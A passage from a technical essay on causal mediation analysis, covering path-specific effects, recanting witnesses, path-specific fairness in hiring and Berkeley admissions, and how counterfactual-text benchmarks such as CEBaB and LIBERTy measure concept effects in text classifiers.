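Avin and colleagues illustrate the difference with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as though they had never received the drug. The researcher can estimate this from data because headaches affect survival only through painkillers. The same effect for antibiotics can't be estimated from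 data, because pneumonia also affects survival directly. The calculation would have to use the pneumonia a patient has with AZT to determine survival, but the pneumonia the same patient would have without AZT to determine antibiotic use.

In 2001, Pearl reported that some path-specific effects cannot be computed from data even when all noise terms are independent, but he left open which ones can. Avin and colleagues later showed that, when the noise terms are independent and the analyst has recorded every variable, experiments determine a path-specific effect if and only if it has no recanting witness. In the restaurant example, natural effects could not be determined because mood was a recanting witness.

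Even estimating the effect along the path through experience alone requires data on education, because education influences both experience and the score. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies the case where a variable in this role is unrecorded.

### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove their result with two models that match in every possible experiment but have different path-specific effects. The following version uses their numbers in a hiring setting.

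A third of women and two-thirds of men have a degree. Everyone with a degree gets a graduate job, and nobody else does. The classifier shortlists every CV that shows a degree or a graduate job, and a random half of the rest. The two models differ only in which candidates would have a degree if they were women and which would have one if they were men.

| Share of candidates | Model 1: degree as a woman / as a man | Model 2: degree as a woman / as a man |
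|---|---|---|
| one third | yes / no | yes / yes |
| one third | no / yes | no / yes |
| one third | no / yes | no / no |

To isolate the route gender → degree → job → shortlist, the CV must show the degree the candidate would have as a woman and the job the candidate would have as a man. In Model 1, everyone would have a degree either as a woman or as a man, but not both, so every CV shows either a degree or a graduate job, and the classifier shortlists them all. In Model 2, a third of the CVs show neither, and the classifier shortlists half of those, so it shortlists 5/6 of the CVs overall. It shortlists 2/3 of ordinary women's CVs, so the effect along this route is 1/3 in Model 1 and 1/6 in Model 2.

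No experiment can distinguish the models, because an experiment reveals each candidate's degree under only one gender. In a large enough sample, a third of women and two-thirds of men would have degrees under either model. Assuming independent noise does not help, since the same equation and the same noise determine both of a candidate's possible degrees.

This problem does not arise in the linear example. Raising education by 0.5 adds 0.15 to the score no matter which candidates gain the education, so only the average difference between men and women matters. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception for this reason.

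Another solution is to change the definition. *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) proposes path-specific effects that can be identified from data even when there is a recanting witness. A related approach replaces one of the two conflicting values with a random draw, a "recanting twin". In the hiring case, the CV would show the degree the candidate would have as a woman, and the job would follow from the degree of a randomly drawn man or woman. The classifier would shortlist 8/9 of the CVs when the draw is a man and 7/9 when it is a woman, a difference of 1/9. This difference is the same in both models, but it is not the path-specific effect in either.

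### What a text generator can compute

Whoever builds a text generator knows its equations and noise, and so can calculate path effects that no experiment reveals. Pearl expresses the effect for a single case in terms of these equations and noise. In CV screening, for example, the generator runs the education equation twice with the same noise, once for a woman and once for a man, and passes each result to the equation that needs it. A language model then writes the CV, and the classifier scores it. Toker and colleagues' LIBERTy benchmark, which includes a CV-screening graph, has the equations this calculation requires.

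To measure the route from education straight to the score, the CV would list the education that a woman would have had as a man, alongside the career she has had with her actual education. An employer might find this combination slightly odd, but it need not be contradictory, and the classifier can score it.

The result depends on which equations the author writes into the generator. Model 1 would give 1/3 and Model 2 would give 1/6, and no one could tell from real CVs which model was right.

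### Which route gets the interaction

Even with known equations, the effects along the four routes need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the classifier weights experience more heavily for men, adding 0.2 × gender × experience to the score. The average man has an experience of 0.4, so this term adds 0.08 and raises the total effect to 0.48. Under Pearl's definition, which keeps all the other routes at their reference values, the four effects are still 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10. They sum to 0.40, which omits the 0.08 from the interaction, just as the natural direct and indirect effects of service left out its interaction with food.

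To account for the total effect, an analyst can switch the routes from "woman" to "man" one at a time and credit each route with the increase its switch produces. The credit each route receives depends on the order in which the analyst switches them.

| When the direct route switches | Direct | Education only | Experience only | Education, then experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before both experience routes | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
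| after "experience only", before the other | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| after "education, then experience", before the other | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| after both experience routes | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The direct route accounts for between 10% and 27% of the same total effect.

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, by Daniel and colleagues (2015), counts exactly 24 ways to split a total effect when there are two mediators and the first influences the second. The count is easy to check. While the analyst measures one route, each of the other three can be at either value, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of each effect. Choosing one version for each of the four routes gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible sums. For a sum to equal the total effect whatever the equations are, it has to start with every route at the reference value, end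 with every route changed, and begin each step where the previous one ended. Each valid sum is therefore an order for switching four routes, and there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. (The example produces only four different splits because its one interaction leaves the education-only route unaffected.)

With one mediator, there are two routes and two orders. The two orders are the two pairings of direct and indirect effects from the restaurant example. With two mediators that don't influence each other, there are three routes and six orders. With three mediators in sequence, there are eight routes and 8! = 40,320 orders.

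Some of these splits are easier to estimate from data than others. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) details one order, switching first the direct route, then the route through the first mediator alone, then the route through both mediators, and finally the route through the second mediator alone. Only the stage after the second switch requires two values of the first mediator. Data can therefore determine the first and last effects and the sum of the middle two, but not how to divide that sum.

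Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging over all 24 orders. In the example, the averages are 0.09 for the direct route, 0.15 for the route through education alone and 0.12 for each of the other two routes. The averages add up to the total effect, but the paper mentions no experiment with more than one mediator whose results these averages would describe.

The choice of order made little difference in data from 1,275 men in the Russian city of Izhevsk. Heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by an estimated 7.6 mmHg, with a wide confidence interval of 3.9 to 11.4. The mediators were body mass index and GGT, a liver enzyme. The effect through GGT alone ranged only from 2.85 to 3.10 across its eight versions, and the direct effect from 5.07 to 5.25. These figures assume that a man's body mass index with heavy drinking and without it are perfectly correlated, given his background characteristics.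 Nobody can observe that correlation, but the results barely changed when the analysis was repeated with lower values, including zero.

However, they had found only weak evidence of interactions, and without interactions all 24 splits give the same result. A neural network that reads CVs may well combine gender, education and experience far less additively.

### Removing the unfair routes

Path-specific effects are popular in research on fairness because people often object to only some of the ways gender or race can influence a decision. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference On Outcomes*, define discrimination as the presence of certain path-specific effects and call the choice of paths "a domain specific issue". Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person's protected characteristic been different.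 This stricter standard counts the whole effect as unfair, although they also discuss a version that exempts some paths. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, require the decision to stay the same only when the characteristic changes along the unfair paths.

Chiappa and Gillam analyze a linear model with the same arrows as the hiring example, plus a confounder. They treat the direct effect and any effect through the first mediator as unfair. With the hiring numbers, their formula gives an unfair effect of 0.05 + 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30. The remaining 0.10, which passes through experience alone, counts as fair.

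They then correct individual predictions. For example, a man with an education of 1.2 and an experience of 1.0 has a score of 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.91.

1. Remove the effect of gender on education, which leaves 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7.
2. Remove the part of his experience that came from the extra education, which leaves 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
3. Treat his gender as "woman" in the score equation, which gives 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.61.

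The score falls by exactly 0.30, but a man with more education than other men still scores higher than they do. Nabi and Shpitser's method averages over the variables that the unfair paths reach, so it loses this information about individuals.

Chiappa and Gillam compared the two methods on census records of 48,842 people, using them to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Both methods treated the direct effect of sex, and its effect through marital status, as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser's method reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%. Chiappa and Gillam's method was 79% accurate at one stage of training, but with more training its accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a dummy classifier. Accuracy does not show that the predictions are fair, since nobody knows the true equations behind census records.

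Subtracting the unfair effect gives the same answer as the three steps above only because the model is linear. Suppose again that the classifier has an interaction, giving men extra credit for experience, and that only the direct route is unfair. If an analyst measures the direct effect as 0.05 and subtracts it, men remain 0.43 ahead. If the analyst instead replaces "man" with "woman" in the score equation, men remain 0.35 ahead, because this also removes the extra credit. The second correction is better if the aim is to treat identical CVs the same.

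### The Berkeley admissions case

The usual example in this literature is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In a dataset of 4,526 applicants, the university admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women. Women applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Chiappa and Gillam conclude that the gap arises entirely through the choice of department, and they regard this path as "not unfair".

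The counts for the six departments, which the statistical software R includes as a sample dataset, give a less clear result. If women had kept their choices of department but each department had admitted them at its rate for men, 30.2% would have got in instead of 30.4%. The direct effect of sex is then practically zero. But if men had kept their choices and each department had admitted them at its rate for women, 51.6% would have got in instead of 44.5%. On that calculation, the departments favoured women by seven percentage points. Nearly all of the difference comes from one department, which admitted 82% of its 108 female applicants and 62% of its 825 male ones. Few women applied there, so it has little effect on the first calculation.

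Both calculations assume that no hidden factor, such as the strength of the candidates, affects both department choice and admission. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) notes that most papers on causal fairness mention the Berkeley case, but finds none that settles whether the admissions were fair if such unobserved confounding is possible.

Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on a version of the real data to which they had added discrimination against women, because the original data have no known answer. Predictions that used both department and sex were 71.6% accurate, and those that used department alone were 67.9%. Their method, which had to remove the direct effect of sex, reached 67.1%. This result shows that the method can remove a direct effect without losing much other information, at least when the graph has one mediator and the discrimination is artificial.

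### Who decides which routes are fair

Whether the Berkeley gap is unfair depends on how one interprets the arrow from sex to department. Kusner and colleagues accept the gap if the department is a choice under the applicant's control. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) considers the possibility that cultural pressure steers women away from some departments, which would make the path through department unfair as well. Both accounts use the same graph and data, but the unfair effect is close to zero in the first and about 14 percentage points in the second.

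Each account is partly right if some women chose their departments freely and others gave in to pressure. A single arrow from sex to department combines these two routes. An analyst could separate them by adding a variable for discouragement, then call one route fair and the other unfair. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) adds a different variable to the Berkeley case, a source of funding that also depends on the applicant's gender. A more detailed graph only helps if someone has collected the data for it, and admissions records do not show who felt discouraged.

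The arrow from department to admission is also open to dispute. A university decides how many places each department has. If it gave fewer places to the subjects that women prefer, it could be responsible for the gap even if every department treated men and women identically. Whether a route is legitimate therefore depends partly on whose conduct is in question. In the legal disputes that Pearl describes, the employer has to show that sex did not directly influence the hiring decision, and the influence of sex on applicants' qualifications is not at issue. A government that wanted to know whether its schools serve girls as well as boys would care about that influence.

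These judgements have to come from outside the data and the causal graph. Courts and legislators make some of them, and institutions make others through their policies. If nobody does, the analyst who draws the graph decides by default, so auditors should state which routes they counted as unfair and on whose authority. In the hiring example, the unfair part of the 0.40 is 0.05 if only the direct route is unfair, 0.30 if every route through education is unfair as well, and the full 0.40 under counterfactual fairness.

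*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the influence of race through college preparation but not through test scores, which may reflect access to test coaching or cultural bias in the tests. If the quality of an applicant's schooling affects both preparation and test scores, schooling is a recanting witness, and the committee cannot use data to estimate the size of the effect it wants to remove. Nabi and Shpitser say that in such cases nobody can remove the discrimination without making further assumptions.

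## What edited, generated and matched texts measure

A benchmark for explanation methods needs correct answers to compare them with. For a text classifier, the correct answer for one concept is the difference between the score of the original text and the score of the text as it would have been with the concept changed. Someone has to produce the changed text, and how they produce it determines which effect the benchmark measures.

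### People who rewrite one aspect

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB from 2,299 reviews on the restaurant site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to edit each review toward a goal, such as making the service negative, so that it read as the customer would have written it if only that aspect had been different. This brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers then labelled every text's food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal.

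The quantity they set out to measure is the individual causal concept effect:

ICaCE = E[N(x) | do(C = c′), U = u] − N(x_u)

Here N is the classifier, x_u is the original review, and u is the background state. The formula sets the concept to c′ and keeps u. It allows the other concepts to change as a result, so it describes the total effect for one review. The crowdworkers had instructions to keep the other concepts unchanged, so the edited reviews measure a held-fixed effect. Goyal and colleagues' definition of the CaCE had the same mismatch.

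The formula and the edits agree if no concept influences another. CEBaB seems to assume this, since its graph has no arrow from one aspect to another. The mismatch matters only if one aspect can affect another, for example if rude service can make diners think less of the food.

The table gives the average change when an aspect goes from negative to positive, first in the workers' star ratings and then in the predictions of a classifier built on BERT.

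| Aspect | Workers' rating (stars) | Classifier's prediction (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The two columns put the aspects in the same order, and Abraham and colleagues consider them well aligned. But the classifier reacts to service almost 50% more strongly than people do.

The 0.98 for service leaves out any effect of better service on the customer's opinion of the food, and the size of that effect is unknown for OpenTable's customers. In the running example, a polite waiter gets 40% of diners to like the food who otherwise wouldn't. If the same were true of these customers, and service and food did not interact, this indirect effect would add about 0.4 × 1.84 = 0.74 stars. The total effect of service would then be about 1.7 stars, close to that of food.

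A review labeled "unknown" for service leaves the service out, but the meal still included some, so changing the label from negative to unknown changes only what the review says. The published averages also do not add up across the three labels. Going from negative to unknown service adds 0.91 stars and going from unknown to positive adds 0.53, for a total of 1.44, but the average for going directly from negative to positive is 0.98. The two steps would add up exactly for any one set of reviews, so the averages must come from different sets. An average effect in CEBaB therefore depends partly on which reviews received which edits.

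### Language models as editors

Gat and colleagues replaced the crowdworkers with ChatGPT. Their prompt names the concept to change and the confounders to leave alone. They tried it with and without worked examples, and trained a much smaller model, T5, on pairs of original reviews and human edits. They scored each method by how far its predicted effects were from the effects of CEBaB's human edits, averaging three distance measures. The average error was 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples, 0.30 for ChatGPT with three examples, and 0.28 for T5. Picking a random review with the desired service gave 0.66.

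The model trained on human edits unsurprisingly came closest to human edits, because the comparison favors methods that, like the crowdworkers, hold everything but the concept fixed.

An edit leaks when it changes something it wasn't supposed to change. For example, a language model asked to make the waiter friendly may also make a remark about the dining room more positive. Gat and colleagues checked for leaks when they prepared training data for a second method. They trained small classifiers to recognise each aspect, ran them on ChatGPT's edits, and discarded any edit that changed a concept meant to stay fixed.

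Whether a change counts as a leak depends on which effect the analyst wants to measure. If an edit to what a text says about the service also improves its remarks about the fish, the edit has leaked when the analyst wants the effect with other concepts held fixed, but it may be correct when the analyst wants the total effect. A filter can only check the concepts on its list, so it misses changes in anything without a label, such as tone.

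### Finding a review instead of writing one

Running a language model on every review is slow. The second method of Gat and colleagues, matching, is up to a thousand times faster because it searches a pool of existing reviews instead. To estimate how good service would affect a given review's score, it finds a similar review that describes good service and compares the two scores. The estimate therefore depends on how similarity is defined.

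They trained a network to place each review closest to ChatGPT's edits of it. Next closest were to be other people's reviews that have the desired service and match on the concepts that must be held fixed under the causal graph. Edits that changed the wrong concept were to be further away, and reviews that differ on the fixed concepts furthest. The error was 0.52, lower than for every other matching method they tried but much higher than for the edits. When they added the human-written counterfactuals to the pool, the error fell to 0.09, because the network usually selected them as matches.

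Abraham and colleagues had already tried a cruder version. Their baseline labels the aspects of a review, changes the label for service, and picks any original review with the resulting set of labels. It beat nearly all the published explanation methods they compared it with. The S-Learner, one of the few that matched it on any measure, is a regression that predicts the classifier's output from all the concept labels. It estimates an effect by changing one label and taking the difference between the two predictions.

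Both methods leave the other labels unchanged, so they estimate a held-fixed effect, which the human edits also measure. The running example shows how much the choice of effect matters, because every number in the table is an "effect of service" under some definition, for the same reviews and classifier.

| Procedure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the remarks about the waiter in reviews of rude waiters | 0.28 |
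| Rewrite them in reviews of polite waiters, and reverse the sign | 0.36 |
| Do both and pool the results | 0.32 |
| Let the food respond to the new waiter, then write a new review | 0.52 |
| Compare the average scores of the two groups of reviews | 0.52 |
| Match reviews of rude waiters to reviews of polite ones with the same food | 0.28 |
| Fit a linear formula with service and food | 0.328 |
| Match reviews of rude waiters to the nearest score among polite ones | 0.04 |

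The natural and total direct effects in the first two rows differ because each review already contains the opinion of the food that the diner formed with the actual waiter. CEBaB treats a change from positive to negative as a change from negative to positive with the sign reversed, so its averages mix the two effects.

Comparing the two groups of reviews gives the correct total effect here because service has no confounder. On CEBaB, the same comparison did worse than the baseline. Some of its error must come from confounding, but if service influences opinions of the food, some would come from a correct total effect being scored as an error.

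The 0.328 is a weighted average of the effect of service when the food is good (0.4) and when it is poor (0.2). Ordinary least squares weights each group of reviews by its share of the total times the variance of service within it. Food is good in 60% of reviews, and service is good in two-thirds of those, so their weight is 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.133. Food is poor in the other 40%, and service is good in a quarter of those, so their weight is 0.4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 0.075. The average is (0.133 × 0.4 + 0.075 × 0.2) / 0.208 = 0.328. If the analyst leaves food out of the regression, the coefficient of service becomes 0.52.

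A regression on all the concepts therefore mixes two kinds of effect in its coefficients. The coefficient of service leaves out the influence service has through food, but the coefficient of food (0.48) leaves nothing out, because food influences no other concept. An analyst comparing the coefficients would conclude that food matters more than service, although service has a slightly larger total effect (0.52) than food (0.50).

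Leaving the mediator out of the matching does not always give the total effect. In CEBaB's graph, the state of affairs at the restaurant influences both service and food, as good management might. Matching on food removes the influence of management, which is why Gat and colleagues ask for agreement on it. But if waiters also influence opinions of the food, matching on food removes the indirect effect too. To estimate the total effect, the analyst would have to record the quality of the management and match on that instead.

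### Letting the concepts follow before writing the text

Toker and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing review by defining the process that generates the texts. Their benchmark, LIBERTy, has three datasets of synthetic texts, each with its own causal graph. The classifier predicts whether a nurse will experience violence at work from an interview, an illness from the symptoms in a medical forum post, or the quality of a job applicant from a personal statement. Equations generate the values of the concepts, and GPT-4o turns these values into a text of 300 to 350 words.

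To make a counterfactual, they follow Pearl's three steps and have GPT-4o write the whole text again. One of their examples is a male nurse in a psychiatric department. The graph has an arrow from gender to department, with departments numbered from 0 to 3:

department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise, rounded to a whole number

Gender is coded 1 for men and this nurse's race is coded 0, so his value before the noise is 0.9. He works in psychiatry, which is number 2, so his noise is at least 0.6. For a woman the value before the noise is 0.4, and with the same noise the counterfactual nurse works in intensive care, which is number 1. A crowdworker told to change only the gender would have left her in psychiatry.

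Toker and colleagues concede that their equations do not mirror the real world, but argue that this does no harm because they aim to measure effects within the explained model. This argument is weaker for total effects than for direct ones, because total effects also depend on the equations. If the 0.5 in the equations were 1.0, gender would move more nurses between departments, and its total effect on a classifier that uses department would probably change even if the classifier stayed the same.

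### Ranking the concepts

Some explanation methods return scores on an arbitrary scale, so their numbers can't be compared directly with an effect. Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, under which a method should rank one concept change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. Toker and colleagues turned this into a score. For each text, pair of concept changes and output class, they check whether the difference between the method's two numbers has the same sign as the difference between the two reference effects. The score is the share of signs that agree, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

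Whether a method meets even this weak requirement depends on the choice of effect. In the running example, service ranks above food by total effect, 0.52 to 0.50, but below it by held-fixed effect, 0.32 to 0.50. A method that estimates one effect perfectly would therefore rank the two concepts wrongly by the other. Gat and colleagues prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, but the proof assumes that the approximate texts receive, on average, the score that an intervention would produce. Edits that hold food fixed do not satisfy this assumption if service influences food.

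### Why edits won on one benchmark and lost on the other

On LIBERTy, the best matching method did better than edits by a language model, the reverse of the result on CEBaB. Averaging over five classifiers and three datasets, Toker and colleagues found an error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49 for edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an error of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74 for the best matching method. Each cell in the table gives the error, then the order-faithfulness. "Same concepts" means matching on the predicted values of all the other concepts, and "fine-tuned" means matching with a network trained to predict the label.

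| Dataset | Concepts that have a mediator | Edits | Same concepts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | 5 of 7 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.32 / 0.76 |
| Symptom posts | 2 of 7 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.48 / 0.69 | 0.36 / 0.75 |
| Personal statements | 6 of 8 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.35 / 0.72 |

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference texts. People wrote CEBaB's counterfactuals by editing, and language models imitate human edits well, especially on short, simple texts. In LIBERTy, an edit has to reproduce what the equations and GPT-4o would have generated, and the editing model has no access to either. Matched texts come from the same process as the reference texts, so they have the right properties even if nobody knows what those properties are.

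Alternatively, the benchmarks may measure different effects. CEBaB's reference holds the other concepts fixed, while LIBERTy's lets them respond to the concept being changed. Edits that change only what the prompt mentions would then score well on CEBaB and badly on LIBERTy, regardless of their quality.

The experiment with four prompts bears on this. It used the personal statements and three of the classifiers.

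| Prompt | What it asks of the other concepts | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | keep all other aspects unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix Confounders | keep the confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | keep the confounders, adjust the mediators if necessary | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fix All | adjust whatever depends on the changed concept | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The prompt names are confusing. Toker and colleagues describe "Fix All" as holding every other concept fixed, but the prompt they print lists the concepts with a note that linked ones may need adjusting. They also call "Mediators and Confounders" the best prompt and use it everywhere else, although "Fix All" did better on both measures.

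The only prompt that holds everything fixed did worst, as the rival explanation predicts. But the differences between prompts are small, and other evidence counts against that explanation. The main comparison already used a prompt that lets the mediators change, so the edits were at least meant to capture the total effect. Matching on the same concepts holds the mediators fixed, which is the wrong target for LIBERTy, yet its error for these three classifiers averaged 0.40, well below that of any prompt.

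The symptom posts are the strongest evidence against different targets being the main problem. In these posts, the illness causes the symptoms, and only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, headache. A perfect edit to any of the other five symptoms would change nothing else, so the two target effects are the same for those five. Under that explanation, the edits should have done best on these posts, but they did worst.

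That result is also a problem for part of the paper's explanation. If fever influences no other symptom, an editor can remove it from a post without knowing any equations. The remaining explanation is the difference between editing a text and rewriting it. In one published pair, the only intended change is the removal of slight weakness, but GPT-4o's new version also leaves out the fatigue, rearranges much of the post, and adds that the symptoms make it hard to keep up with a niece and nephew. In another, an applicant's background goes from low to medium socioeconomic status, and the new statement also mentions opportunities to lead teams. A classifier may react to these extra changes, which are in the reference itself and would not appear in a careful edit.

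The comparison is also uneven because Toker and colleagues average each matching estimate over three texts but do not describe doing so for the edits. Gat and colleagues found that such averaging improved every method, including edits. The winning method is odd too, because it matches texts using a network trained to predict the label, which may treat two texts as similar merely because they deserve similar labels. In the extreme case it would match by score alone, as in the last row of the restaurant table. There, a review with a rude waiter and good food scores 0.5, and the closest score among reviews with polite waiters is 0.3, for one with poor food. Matching these two reviews puts the effect of better service at −0.2, whereas holding the food fixed would give +0.4. On CEBaB, a network fine-tuned in this way had an error of 0.66, no better than random matching. It is unclear why the same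 idea won on LIBERTy, and neither explanation of the reversal accounts for it.

LIBERTy already contains most of what a proper test would need. In many of its pairs, the noise keeps every other concept the same when one concept changes, so the held-fixed and total effects use the same concept values. The target effect explains the reversal if edits beat matching on those pairs and lose on the rest, but not if they lose on both.

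A second test would use the generator to write another reference for every pair, with the target concept changed and all other concepts kept at their original values, and score every method against both references. Under the rival explanation, "Only Change" would be the best prompt against the new reference and the worst against the old one. A third test would give the editing model the new value of every mediator. If its errors disappeared, they occurred because the model lacked the equations, and if they persisted, the cause would be how GPT-4o writes.

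### Wording and arithmetic

Word problems are a simpler case because arithmetic determines which influences are legitimate. In 2022 Stolfo and colleagues measured how the parts of a word problem affect a language model's answer. The wording determines which operation is needed, and it may also influence the answer independently of that operation.

Suppose the problem is "Mia has seven marbles and finds two more." Replacing it with a story about losing two marbles changes both the words and the operation, so this measures the total effect of the wording, which should be large. Replacing it with a story about seven buses and two more that arrive changes the words but keeps the numbers and the operation, so this measures the direct effect, which should be zero in a model that does the arithmetic properly. The same distinction applies to the numbers, since seven plus two can become five plus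 four without changing the correct answer.

In such studies, the measured effect can depend on how one averages the changes. For example, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but not the other way round. With "no" in place of "a" or "an", the direction reverses, so "I saw no animal" implies "I saw no dog", but not the other way round. Suppose a model is asked whether one sentence implies the other and answers yes or no correctly in all four cases. Replacing "a" or "an" with "no" then changes one answer from yes to no and the other from no to yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the average change is zero, although the share of answers that change is 100%.

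LIBERTy has a version of each approach. To rank the concepts for the whole dataset, Toker and colleagues average the effect on each class over all texts and then take the absolute value, so a concept that helps some candidates and harms others can appear unimportant. To measure a classifier's sensitivity to a concept, they take absolute values for each text and then average. This keeps opposite effects from canceling, but it also counts reactions to accidental changes of wording. In the nurse interviews, the language model Llama 3.1 has a sensitivity between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts, from race to seniority. This similarity suggests that the model is reacting to the rewriting more than to the concepts themselves.

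### GPT-4o and the applicant's gender

Toker and colleagues conclude from these sensitivities that some language models largely ignore demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. For gender in the personal statements, GPT-4o's sensitivity is 0.208, while the reference value, the sensitivity of the equations themselves, is 0.369. When a candidate's label changes, one class loses a full unit and another gains it, which adds 2 to the sum. A value of 0.369 therefore corresponds to a new label for about 18% of candidates.

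In this graph, gender has no arrow to the candidate's quality. It influences education, which influences work experience, volunteering, certificates and quality. The 0.369 is therefore entirely an indirect effect. A classifier that did not use the applicant's gender, but weighed the rest of the statement as the equations do, would show an effect close to 0.369. A classifier that shows a smaller effect may give less weight to education, so the smaller effect does not mean that it ignores gender.

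| Concept | Reference | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as a share of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.636 | 0.417 | 66% |
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.208 | 56% |
| Age | 0.913 | 0.355 | 39% |
| Education | 1.357 | 0.679 | 50% |
| Work experience | 0.866 | 0.727 | 84% |

GPT-4o responds to education half as strongly as the equations do, and to gender slightly more than half as strongly. The ratio for race, which also acts only through education in this graph, is higher than the ratio for education. These figures would look much the same if GPT-4o had received no special training about gender or race and simply gave less weight to degrees. In the nurse interviews, its sensitivity to race (0.724) is well above the reference (0.484). Race influences the department there, and GPT-4o's sensitivity to department almost equals the reference, so part of the reaction to race may come through the department.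 Its sensitivity to age in the interviews is 0.300 against a reference of 1.154, which fits the paper's interpretation better.

The total effect can also be low when there is a direct effect. If GPT-4o favoured women over men with the same qualifications, that would partly offset the advantage that men get from the education equation, and the total effect would shrink. A total effect above zero doesn't show discrimination either, since it could come entirely from the applicants' degrees.

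The existing pairs could settle much of this. Under the published equation, changing a candidate from a woman to a man raises education by one level for roughly four candidates in ten. For the other six, gender is the only concept that differs between the two statements. Averaging the signed change in GPT-4o's score over those pairs would cancel most of the effect of accidental rewording and leave the model's average response to the candidate's gender.

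## When one concept acts through another inside the model

Two texts that differ in only one concept can lead a classifier to infer different things about another. For example, a review might complain about a rude waiter and never mention the food. If the classifier has learned from thousands of reviews that rude service and bad food go together, it may infer that the food is probably bad and lower the score for that reason as well as for the rude service.

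Service can affect the score through food by two routes. A rude waiter can make the diner enjoy the food less before the review is written, and a remark about the waiter can change the classifier's estimate of the food. Rewriting only the remarks about the waiter blocks the first route, because the diner's opinion of the food stays the same, but leaves the second open, because the new remarks still change the classifier's estimate.

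### A review that leaves out the food

Suppose a classifier first estimates the probabilities that the service was good (S) and that the food was good (F), then puts both into the formula from the running example, 0.1 + 0.2·S + 0.4·F + 0.2·S·F. When a review doesn't mention the food, the classifier estimates F from what it has learned about diners, giving 0.8 after good service and 0.4 after poor service.

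A review that mentions only a rude waiter then scores 0.26. Editing the review to make the waiter polite raises the score by 0.52, to 0.78. If someone could hold the classifier's internal food estimate at 0.4 during the edit, the score would rise only to 0.54. So 0.28 of the rise comes directly from the service and 0.24 comes through the inferred food. These equal the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect in the original example, because the classifier has learned the diners' proportions. But here the diner's opinion plays no part, and an edit that seems to hold the food fixed still changes the score by 0.52.

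The size of this indirect route depends on how uncertain the text leaves the food quality. If the review says clearly that the fish was bad, the food estimate stays at 0 whatever the waiter did, and the edit adds 0.2. If the review contains a lukewarm remark that satisfied diners write three times as often as dissatisfied ones, Bayes' rule gives a food estimate of 0.67 with a rude waiter and 0.92 with a polite one. The edit then adds 0.49, of which 0.15 comes through the food estimate.

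A classifier can also infer a cause from its effect. In the restaurant, the waiter influences opinions of the food and not the reverse, but a classifier can treat a review that mentions only good food as evidence of a polite waiter (two-thirds of such diners had one), and a review that mentions only bad food as evidence of a rude one. The scores are 0.77 and 0.15, so changing the remark about the food from bad to good adds 0.62, although the effect of food in the running example was 0.5. The extra 0.12 was a confounding error when an analyst compared different people's reviews, but here it is a real effect of the remark on this classifier.

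The causal links between concepts inside a model therefore need not match those in the world. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer, then infers heart attacks from smoking. The first inference reverses the real causal direction, since smoking causes lung cancer, but the model may still predict well.

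### Neurons as mediators

Editing texts cannot separate the 0.28 from the 0.24, because the food estimate is inside the classifier. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, showed how to intervene there. They treated a language model's neurons and attention heads as mediators between its input and its output. (An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes the current one.)

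Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next word. After "The nurse said that", it gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

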